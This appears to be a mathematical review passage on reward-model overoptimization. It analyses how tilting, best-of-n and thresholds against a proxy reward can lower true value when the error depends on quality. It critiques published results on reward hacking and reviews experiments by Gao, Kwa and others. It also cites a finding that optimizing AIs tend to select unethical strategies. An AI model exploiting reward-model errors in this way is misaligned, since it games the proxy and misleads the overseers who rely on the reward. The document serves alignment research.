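If log q is concave, this ratio never decreases as v grows, so a higher score shifts probability towards higher true values. Increasing the threshold or n raises the selected scores, so neither change can lower the mean of V.

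*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) equates log-concavity of independent noise with the monotone likelihood ratio property, the property of the ratio used here. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) credits Paul Milgrom with proving in 1981 that the strict version of this property is equivalent to higher signals being good news under every prior. So without log-concavity, there is a distribution of V for which a higher score is not good news.

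Gaussian and uniform errors are log-concave, and so are errors with densities proportional to exp(−|x|^k/k) for k ≥ 1. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) adds that Efron's theorem holds for whole-number variables that satisfy a discrete version of log-concavity, such as Poisson counts. The ten-point bonus breaks log-concavity because it gives the error density a second peak.

For thresholds alone, the weaker condition that P(X > x) is log-concave in x is enough. The argument is the same, with P(X > t − v) in place of q(u − v). The argument also covers best-of-n, because the runner-up's score tends to rise with n. Under this condition, the ratio in Theorem 6 never increases with t, so it tends to a limit. A positive limit would make the tail at least as heavy as some exponential, so if the tail is super-exponentially light, the limit must be zero and the theorem needs no further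 assumption about the error.

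## When the error depends on true value

The guarantees for tilting assumed that the error X is independent of the true value V under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives examples from evaluating plans. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to judge, so V and X both vary more among them. But some very good plans may be easier to judge, just as a formal proof is easy to check.

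When the error depends on true value, stronger optimization can lower true value even if no tail is heavier than a Gaussian's. The sign of one covariance determines when this happens.

### The slope of true value

Write E_λ, Var_λ and Cov_λ for means, variances and covariances under the tilted policy. The mean true value is

E_λ[V] = E[V exp(λU)] / E[exp(λU)].

Differentiating exp(λU) with respect to λ brings down a factor of U, so the quotient rule gives

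dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V] E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(V, U).

This holds for any joint distribution of V and X for which the means exist. True value rises as long as V and U are positively correlated among the current policy's outputs, and turns down where the correlation becomes negative. Since U = V + X,

Cov_λ(V, U) = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X).

If the error X is independent of true value V, it stays independent under tilting, so Cov_λ(V, X) is zero at every λ and expected true value never falls as optimization gets stronger. If X depends on V, expected true value falls wherever Cov_λ(V, X) is below −Var_λ(V).

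Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the same derivative for a tilt over prompts instead of outputs. A companion formula gives the growth of any class of items, for instance all answers that contain a certain phrase. The logarithm of the class's share of the tilted distribution grows at the rate

E_λ[U | class] − E_λ[U].

A class therefore gains share whenever its current members score above the current average.

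The derivative also generalizes the marginal share, the real fraction of the next small gain in proxy reward. The mean of U grows at the rate Var_λ(U), so the marginal share is

Cov_λ(V, U) / Var_λ(U).

This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts V from U among the current outputs. For independent errors, it equals the variance ratio, which lies between zero and one. For dependent errors, it can be negative or greater than one. Multiplying the slope by β gives the change in true value per nat of KL divergence.

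For the total gain, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an identity that covers any reward, including one that the policy was not optimized for. With W = exp(λU)/Z as the tilting weight,

true gain = Cov(V, W),

where the covariance is under the base policy. The formula for the proxy gain, Cov(U, W), is the special case in which the developers measure the reward they optimize. The derivative of W with respect to λ is W · (U − E_λ[U]), and the base-policy mean of V times this quantity is Cov_λ(V, U). The two covariance formulas are therefore the same fact, one stated for the whole gain and the other for its rate of change.

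The same paper compares the proxy-tilted policy with the ideal policy. Since the ideal policy tilts by V alone, the proxy-tilted policy is the ideal policy tilted once more by the error. Its shortfall in true value is therefore

−Cov*(V, exp(λX)) / E*[exp(λX)],

with the starred covariance and mean under the ideal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe this shortfall as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. The exponential describes the weights, but the shortfall itself need not grow that way. It is zero for an independent error of any size, and it can't exceed the distance between the highest and lowest true values.

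Best-of-n has its own version of the derivative. It multiplies an output's probability by n F(U)^(n−1), where F is the distribution function of the proxy reward, and this is a tilt of strength n − 1 with log F(U) in place of U. Treating n as continuous,

dE[V]/dn = Cov(V, log F(U)),

with the mean and covariance under the best-of-n policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use an equivalent condition to locate the n at which true reward peaks. For soft best-of-n, their condition is that the covariance between true reward and the proxy reward's percentile is zero.

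### Correlated Gaussian errors

Suppose V and X are jointly Gaussian with covariance c. Tilting a joint Gaussian by exp(λV + λX) shifts the two means and leaves the variances and the covariance as they were. So Cov_λ(V, U) equals Var(V) + c at every tilt strength, and

true gain = (Var(V) + c)/β,

error gain = (Var(X) + c)/β,

KL divergence = (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)/(2β²).

True value is linear in 1/β, so it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat. The table uses Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and β = 0.5.

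| Covariance c | Correlation of U and V | True gain | Error gain | KL divergence (nats) | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.35 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −0.25 |

Among outputs from the base policy, a one-point increase in true value changes the average error by c/Var(V), and so changes the average proxy reward by 1 + c/Var(V). Optimization lowers true value only if 1 + c/Var(V) is negative, which means that the reward model gives better outputs lower scores on average. Developers who could measure V on a sample from the base policy would see this before training as a negative correlation between U and V.

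A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size, so c can be below −Var(V) only if Var(X) is greater than Var(V). This explains the condition that Majka and El-Mhamdi place on the variances. Their Lemma 3.1 shows that, with both means at zero and a high threshold t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

Their condition, Var(V) > Var(X), makes the numerator positive for every possible c, so true value grows without limit. The condition is stronger than necessary, because the formula holds without it, as they correctly state in the appendix version, and true value grows whenever c > −Var(V).

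The fraction in the lemma is the real share, which is greater than one if c is below −Var(X). For example, it is 1.33 when Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 0.25 and c = −0.4. A reward model with a real share above one understates differences in quality, so a one-point gain in score corresponds to more than one point of true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that negative covariance raises the mean true value above a threshold and positive covariance lowers it. They compare cases at the same threshold, but negative covariance narrows the spread of U, which makes a given threshold stricter. At a fixed KL divergence, the true gain under tilting is still ρσ_V√(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation of U and V. With Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.25, the share of the gain in U that is real is 0.94 for c = −0.2 and 0.73 for c = 0.2. At 2 nats, however, the positive covariance gives the larger true gain, 1.87 compared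 with 1.74 for the negative one.

They conclude more broadly in their abstract that if value and error are both light-tailed, "dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". The last row of the table is an exception, although their condition on the variances rules it out. Their proof covers only jointly Gaussian variables, and the conclusion fails for other light-tailed pairs.

Optimizing the proxy reward V + X can lower the true value V even if V and the error X are each exactly Gaussian. Let V be standard normal, and let X be 2V if V lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and −2V otherwise. X is Gaussian with variance 4, because flipping the sign of a symmetric variable according to its size doesn't change its distribution. The proxy reward is then 3V for ordinary outputs and −V for extreme ones. Its correlation with V is 0.41 under the base policy, and at λ = 2 the mean true value rises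 from 0 to 1.2. But ordinary outputs can't score above 4.5, while the scores of extremely bad outputs have no upper limit. At λ = 10, nearly all outputs are extremely bad, and the mean true value is about −10.

### Errors of unequal variance

A reward model can mislead developers even if its error averages zero at every level of true value. Suppose that among outputs with true value V = v, the error X is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s²(v). Then V and X are uncorrelated under the base policy, but they are dependent if s² varies with v.

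The mean of exp(λX) among outputs with true value v is exp(λ²s²(v)/2). Before renormalization, tilting therefore multiplies the probability of true value v by

exp(λv + λ²s²(v)/2).

The exponent is λ(v + λs²(v)/2), so an error variance of s² adds as much weight as λs²/2 extra points of true value. This bonus grows with λ, so if true value is bounded, a large enough λ selects the outputs with the noisiest scores, whatever their quality.

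*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, describes optimization as concentrating on regions where a reward model's error is systematically large and positive. In the present case, the average error is zero in every region of true value before optimization. Tilting makes it positive by favouring the overrated outputs in each region, and the mean error at true value v becomes λs²(v). So

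dE_λ[V]/dλ = Var_λ(V) + λ Cov_λ(V, s²(V)).

If the scores of better outputs are at least as noisy as those of worse outputs, the last covariance can't be negative, so true value never falls, even without independence. If the mean of the error also depends on v, it is enough that neither the average proxy reward nor the error variance decreases as v increases.

The formula gives different results for the two patterns in the evaluation of plans. Suppose very good and very bad plans are equally common and equally hard to judge, and both are harder to judge than ordinary ones. Tilting gives both the same bonus for noise, but the very good plans also gain from their true value, so true value rises. If good plans are easier to judge than worse ones, Cov_λ(V, s²(V)) is negative, even though this pattern sounds more favourable. The harm comes from the noise that remains in the scores of the worse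 plans.

A preference for noisy scores doesn't lower true value if the noise is independent of quality. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision maker who chooses among candidates from two groups, using unbiased estimates of quality that are noisier for one group. Suppose two equally large groups of outputs have the same distribution of true value but error variances of 4 and 1. At λ = 2, tilting multiplies the odds of the noisier group by exp(2 × 3), or about 400, giving it 99.8% of the probability. True value still rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward, because true value V and error X are independent across the pooled groups. If the noisier group is also worse on average, the shift toward it lowers true value.

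Lighter tails make this shift more complete. If two groups have Gaussian scores with different variances, the ratio of their tail probabilities grows without limit as the score rises, whereas with Pareto tails of the same exponent it approaches a constant. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (2019) reports a similar contrast for an AI that searches a large set of strategies for high returns. Under mild assumptions, the AI almost certainly picks an unethical strategy if returns are Gaussian or similarly thin-tailed. Heavier tails reduce that probability, but it stays well above the fraction of strategies that are unethical.

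### A reward model that is right 98% of the time

Suppose half of the base policy's outputs are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The reward model scores every good output correctly. Its error on the bad outputs is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1.

This reward model is excellent by the usual measures. The correlation between U and V is 0.82, and the model scores a random good output above a random bad one 97.7% of the time. The error has half the variance of the true value, so the example also satisfies Majka and El-Mhamdi's condition.

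Tilting multiplies the probability of a good output by exp(λ) and that of a bad output by exp(−λ + λ²/2), up to a common constant. The mean true value is the difference between these two weights divided by their sum, which simplifies to

E_λ[V] = tanh(λ − λ²/4).

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | True value | Mean error | Proxy reward | Average score of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
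| 1 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 6 | 18.6 | −1.00 | 5.99 | 4.99 | 5 |

True value peaks at λ = 2, returns to its base level at λ = 4 and tends to −1, the worst possible value, as λ grows. The last column shows why it peaks there. Good outputs always score 1, while bad outputs score λ − 1 on average after tilting, because tilting favours the overrated ones. At λ = 2 both averages are 1, so the covariance of U and V is zero. Beyond that point, bad outputs score higher on average than good ones, so their share grows.

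The proxy reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal when true value starts to fall. True value peaks at a KL divergence of only 0.57 nats, so the decline doesn't require an extreme departure from the base policy. At λ = 4, the KL divergence is 4 nats and the proxy reward is twice what it was at the peak, but true value is no higher than under the base policy.

If two types of output differ by Δ in true value, and the worse type's error variance is larger by δ, the odds of the worse type relative to the better one start to rise at λ = Δ/δ. They return to their base level at λ = 2Δ/δ. Here Δ = 2 and δ = 1. Halving δ would double both values of λ, but both would remain finite for any positive δ.

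The base correlation gives no warning because it determines only the initial slope of true value. The next term in the expansion does show the problem:

true gain ≈ λ Cov(V, U) + (λ²/2) E[(V − E[V])(U − E[U])²],

with all means under the base policy. In the example, this is λ − λ²/4. The second expectation is negative because bad outputs have more widely scattered scores than good ones.

Best-of-n has the same problem. It returns a bad output if any of the n draws is bad and scores above 1 (probability 0.0114 per draw), or if all the draws are bad. The mean true value peaks at 0.84 for n = 6, falls to about zero at n = 61 and tends to −1 as n grows. The peak is higher than with tilting because best-of-n never multiplies an output's probability by more than n, even if its score is very high.

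A threshold does better still, but only if it is set at exactly 1. Outputs that score at least 1 have a mean true value of 0.96. With any higher threshold, no good output passes and the mean is −1. This example solves an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which is to find an unbiased evaluator under which the optimized plan is worse than a random one.

### A more accurate reward with a worse result

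Kwa and colleagues show that without independence, it is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of true value. Their counterexample uses errors of unequal variance. V is standard normal, and the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise.

As the threshold t rises, the mean of V among outputs that pass it tends to 1, not to 0 as they say. An output with V between −1 and 1 passes if its error exceeds t − V. Since the error has standard deviation 2, this has a probability of roughly exp(−(t − V)²/8) for large t. An output outside that range has no error, so it passes only if V itself exceeds t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). For large t, nearly all the outputs that pass therefore have V between −1 and 1. Within that range, a higher V makes passing more likely, by a factor that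 grows like exp(tV/4), so the outputs that pass concentrate just below V = 1.

The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because true value is still bounded in the limit. With an independent error of variance 4, true value would grow without bound. The table compares the two cases.

| Threshold t | Mean of V, error only where V is between −1 and 1 | Mean of V, error for all outputs |
|---|---|---|
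| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| limit | 1 | no limit |

The reward model in the middle column is more accurate than the one with independent errors. It makes the same errors on ordinary outputs but none on the best and worst ones, and its correlation with true value is 0.52 instead of 0.45. It gives a better result at a low threshold. At a high threshold, it does worse because the best outputs no longer get the large positive errors that, under independence, help some of them compete with overrated ordinary outputs.

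Under tilting, the mean true value also tends to 1 as λ grows. It is 0.46 at λ = 1, 0.49 at λ = 2 and 0.77 at λ = 5, whereas an independent error would give gains of 1, 2 and 5.

The result depends on s², the error variance of the ordinary outputs. Tilting multiplies the weight of these outputs by exp(λ²s²/2) and the weight of the outputs without errors by about exp(λ²/2), which comes from the normal tail of V. If s² were below 1, the variance of V, the outputs without errors would eventually dominate and true value would grow without limit. But if V has an upper limit, as in the example with V = ±1, it has no such tail, and even a small extra variance among the worst outputs eventually favours them.

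Earlier experiments found that gold reward fell, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed. They suggest that dependence between error and value explains this. They propose looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people want, so that high-error outputs are no worse than others.

### How often true value can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a general theorem that, for tilting, best-of-n and similar methods, the mean of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as optimization strengthens. They list four possible patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall ("reward hacking"), and a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking").

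The theorem is too broad. Take the example with V = ±1 and add to the true value of every output an independent Gaussian amount with variance 0.1, which the reward model measures correctly. The tilted mean becomes

E_λ[V] = 0.1λ + tanh(λ − λ²/4).

It rises to 0.98 near λ = 2.4, falls to −0.42 near λ = 5.5 and then rises again, passing zero at λ = 10. By then nearly all the outputs come from the bad half, and further tilting can only select the better ones among them. Capping V at ±10 makes it bounded, as the theorem requires, and barely changes these numbers.

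The proof uses Samuel Karlin's result on how often an average can change sign as a distribution shifts upward. The result applies to the average of a fixed function, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a function that changes with the tilt strength.

A correct version uses the mean true value at each proxy reward,

m(u) = E[V | U = u].

Tilting depends only on U, so E_λ[V] is the tilted mean of m(U). Suppose m rises and then falls. For any level ℓ, the difference m(u) − ℓ changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. By Karlin's result, E_λ[V] − ℓ also changes sign at most twice as λ grows, and if it changes twice, it does so in the same order. Because this holds at every level, E_λ[V] has at most one peak and no trough. In general, E_λ[V] can't change direction more often than m does, and if m never falls, expected true value never falls either.

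The number of turns in m is only an upper limit. In the earlier example of a ten-point bonus for a certain phrase, m rises, falls and rises again, but tilting never lowers true value because the error is independent of it.

Khalaf and colleagues predict the pattern from the slope of m at the lowest and highest scores. But when a policy starts from the base distribution, the sign of Cov(V, U) determines whether true value first rises or falls. That covariance depends on every score, so the slope at the lowest scores is not a reliable guide. For example, if m rises over the lowest 1% of scores and falls equally steeply over the rest, true value declines from the start.

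Their synthetic experiment does satisfy the corrected condition. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and scored them with a learned reward model as the proxy. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except in a top fraction of the scores, where they made it decrease as the proxy reward increased. As n grew, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. All the rewards are bounded, and the error is zero for every response outside the top fraction.

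## What measurements on reward models show

If true value and error are independent Gaussians, a reward model's scores on the base policy's outputs should have Gaussian tails. The gain in those scores should be proportional to √KL, and the gold reward should rise in fixed proportion to the proxy reward. Measurements roughly support the predictions about tails and √KL, but the gold reward often peaks and then falls instead of rising in fixed proportion to the proxy.

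### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues published an experiment whose design later studies follow. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

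Writing d for √KL, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), still predicted the gold reward well when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold rewards. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

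In the independent Gaussian model, β would be zero for tilting and close to zero for best-of-n. If the proxy gain is s · d for some slope s, the best-of-n formula gives a real share of (α − βd)/s, which falls steadily as d grows. The marginal share is (α − 2βd)/s, which reaches zero at the peak and is negative beyond it.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward tests the fixed proportion without using KL divergence. If gold reward and the proxy's error are independent Gaussians, the plot is a straight line for any method that selects on proxy reward alone. The measured curves rise, flatten and then fall. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look similar on this plot, although reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to get equally far. It also began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, and peaked at a higher gold reward.

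One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer, so gold rewards are also an imperfect measure of quality.

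In some of the reinforcement learning runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. If the penalty had changed only how strongly the policy selected for proxy reward, the independent Gaussian model would predict a gain in gold reward equal to a fixed share of the extra proxy reward. The paper cautions that its result may depend on the training settings.

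The same reversal appears when true value is measured by whether an answer is correct, rather than by a reward model's score. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) applied best-of-n to mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions, using three language models and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. As n rose to 1,024, accuracy typically improved at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

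### Interpreting the fitted constants

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the proxy reward's slope to independent noise, and β mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimization then produces answers so long that added length no longer improves them.

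This interpretation implies that retraining the proxy on fresh outputs would reduce only the damage described by β. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold gain under reinforcement learning becomes

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k but does not remove the loss from independent noise. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their fits and left testing it to later work.

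Their interpretation of α assumes that the proxy reward is proportional to d, which was only roughly true. The best-of-n proxy scores were slightly concave in d, and a straight line fitted them poorly. For a Gaussian reward, the best-of-n curve is slightly convex, with the gain per unit of √KL rising from 1.30σ at n = 10 to 1.34σ at n = 10,000. The concavity suggests that the proxy scores had slightly thinner upper tails than a Gaussian. Repeated answers could also contribute, because the formula log n − (n − 1)/n then overstates the KL divergence.

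The size of the gap also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold rewards to unit variance, and rescaled each proxy so that its scores best matched the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. A noisy proxy's score differences are less reliable, so this matching shrinks its scores. This lowers the proxy's slope and hides some of the noise that the gap is supposed to measure.

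### Two explanations for the decline

Kwa and colleagues explain the decline by dependence between error and true value. They suggest that outputs with large errors tend to have features people dislike. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even though open ones do not, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

This explanation is compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation. Unfamiliar outputs are a plausible source of errors, and dependence describes how those errors relate to quality. If a proxy overrates very long answers, and very long answers are bad, both explanations are correct. But unfamiliarity alone would not make true value fall under tilting, because tilting never lowers true value when the error is independent of true value.

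A decline in true value under exact tilting would therefore prove that the error depends on true value. Declines under other methods are weaker evidence, because best-of-n can lower true value for a while even when the error is independent, and reinforcement learning may not select on scores alone. Dependence is still the most plausible explanation, and it doesn't require an unusual error. The proxy only has to score bad outputs less consistently than good ones.

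### Tests for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat generated, each starting from five random tokens.

They judged the tails mainly from three kinds of plot. A normal probability plot sets the sorted scores against the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size, so Gaussian scores lie on a straight line. An exponential probability plot does the same for an exponential distribution, and a curve that bends downwards at the top indicates a lighter tail. A Hill plot shows

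(1/k) Σ log(U₍ᵢ₎ / U₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1 to k,

for different values of k, where U₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score. If the tail falls like x^(−a), the plot settles near 1/a. For a light tail it keeps drifting.

Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately Gaussian, with a somewhat longer lower tail. The exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill plot did not stabilize. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens were also approximately Gaussian. The evidence for Starling on random tokens was less clear. Its scores had a slightly longer upper tail than a Gaussian, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was around 0.20 at the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere.

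A Hill estimate of 0.20 is little evidence of a heavy tail. For a power-law tail, it would mean an exponent of 5, but a standard Gaussian gives about 0.21 when the estimate uses the top 5% of scores and about 0.13 when it uses the top 1%. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, although this has no effect on optimization. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample, because nobody uses a random-token generator as a base policy.

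A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, which for a Gaussian are those more than 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. To look further out, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring texts with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. After 1,000 iterations on texts of 133 tokens, the highest-scoring text had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama.

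They then considered a policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

They give Llama's mean reward as 0.3329 and the policy's gain as 0.0257, but the gain should be 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019. A mean of −0.3329 would give 0.0257, so they may have dropped a minus sign. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With a Gaussian reward, tilting to the same divergence would raise the mean by 5.2 standard deviations.

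The calculation rules out this one text as a way to raise the reward substantially with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't measure the tail, which depends on the combined probability of all texts with equally high scores. Any particular text of 133 tokens is improbable, even if many others score equally high. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

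### Light tails without independence

Light tails in the proxy reward U do tell us something about the error X if X and the true value V are independent. In that case, for any level v that V sometimes exceeds,

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > v) · P(X > t − v),

so a heavy upper tail in X would make U heavy-tailed too. Without independence, heavy tails in V and X could cancel in the sum. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unlikely in practice.

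The argument assumes independence and so can't establish it. A histogram of proxy scores doesn't show which high-scoring outputs are good. Suppose the proxy score U is exactly Gaussian with mean zero. A perfect reward model (V = U), one that ranks every output backwards (V = −U) and one whose scores are unrelated to quality would all produce the same histogram. Optimization raises true value in the first case, lowers it in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third. To distinguish these cases, researchers need true values for the same outputs.

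### Differences between prompts

Tilting takes place within each prompt, so the relevant tail is that of the scores for a single prompt. Hsu and colleagues measured it for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, using 1,024 responses per prompt. They scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and described the top of each distribution by a number κ such that

P(1 − U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ) for small u.

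Halving the distance from the maximum halves the number of responses within that distance if κ = 1, and reduces it to about a thousandth if κ = 0.1.

They estimated κ for each prompt with a version of the Hill estimator, and the estimates varied widely between prompts. Some of the spread is sampling error. Their rule uses the top 32 of the 1,024 scores, so each estimate has a standard error of about 18% even if the formula is exact. The estimates also depend on the value they take as the maximum reward.

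Hsu and colleagues use "heavy" in an unusual sense, calling a tail heavy if κ is large, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. All their rewards are bounded, so every prompt has a super-exponentially light tail as defined here. Differences in κ still affect optimization. When tilting is strong, the average distance from the maximum is about 1/(κλ), so at the same λ a prompt with κ = 0.1 stays ten times as far from its maximum as one with κ = 1.

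Gold rewards also deviate from a Gaussian. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, plots the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards. All four distributions had longer lower tails than upper ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Lam's correction to the square-root law gives a rough estimate of how this skewness affects the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, a Gaussian reward can gain 1.41σ. A skewness of −0.22 lowers this to about 1.34σ, and a skewness of −0.75 to about 1.16σ.

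### How close training comes to the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four common methods with the tilted policy's frontier, which they estimated from 10,000 outputs per prompt. In the safety task, they optimized the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In the summarization task, they optimized a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gain in the optimized reward over the KL divergences they covered, which went up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarization.

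| Method | Safety: gain | Share of limit | Summarization: gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The PPO figure for summarization comes from one of two noisy runs excluded from the main comparison. The best remaining run gained 0.187.

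Best-of-n also lay on or near the frontier at smaller n. For a Gaussian reward, it should achieve 92% to 95% of the gain from tilting for n between 10 and 10,000. The even closer match at the largest KL divergences is partly due to the method. With 10,000 outputs, the estimated KL divergence can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, so at 9.14 nats nearly all the weight must fall on the highest-scoring output for each prompt. Best-of-10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs, so the two gains must be similar there.

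The shortfall of the three training algorithms agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n. The algorithms' ranking depends on the measure. GRPO reached a higher maximum than PPO in both tasks, but PPO had a larger area under the curve of reward against KL divergence in all five runs of each task.

The frontier formula applies to any reward distribution, so the success of best-of-n is not evidence that rewards are Gaussian. These experiments also don't show how much of the gain was real, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the same reward they optimized.

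### The ceiling set by finite preference data

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but they found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies predicted preferences barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

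They derive the law from a simple model. A large pool contains every possible response, and the gold rewards of the responses are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy knows the results of M comparisons, but whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. No policy can then gain more than

σ√(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

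The KL term is the usual upper bound for a Gaussian reward. The data term follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best suitable response from the comparisons, or an average response if none of them is better. The expected gain from that choice is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

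To show that the law has the right form, they compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. If the labels contain no errors, these comparisons reveal the full ranking of the responses. For large datasets and KL limits, a policy that uses this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. They prove a similar result for noisy labels.

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of comparisons, and raising it from 3σ to 4σ takes about 33 times as many. The formula also suggests a KL limit of about log(pM) nats, because a larger divergence can't add much gain.

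The independent-noise model has no such ceiling because it assumes that every output's score reflects that output's own true value, however rare the output is. The expected true value then rises by ρ² for each point of proxy reward, at any score. A proxy trained on a finite dataset can't meet the model's assumption because it can't have learned something new about every possible output.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold gain over the values of n they tried.

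For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a + b√log M, with a and b as free constants, fitted the peak gains of ten models with an R² of 0.992. Replacing √log M with log M gave 0.990, with √M 0.803, and with M 0.571. For the two larger proxies, the √log M fit had R² values of 0.989 and 0.972. Sampling the labels at random according to the difference in gold reward changed about a third of them and lowered R² to between 0.947 and 0.963, below the range of 97% to 99% given in the paper's abstract.

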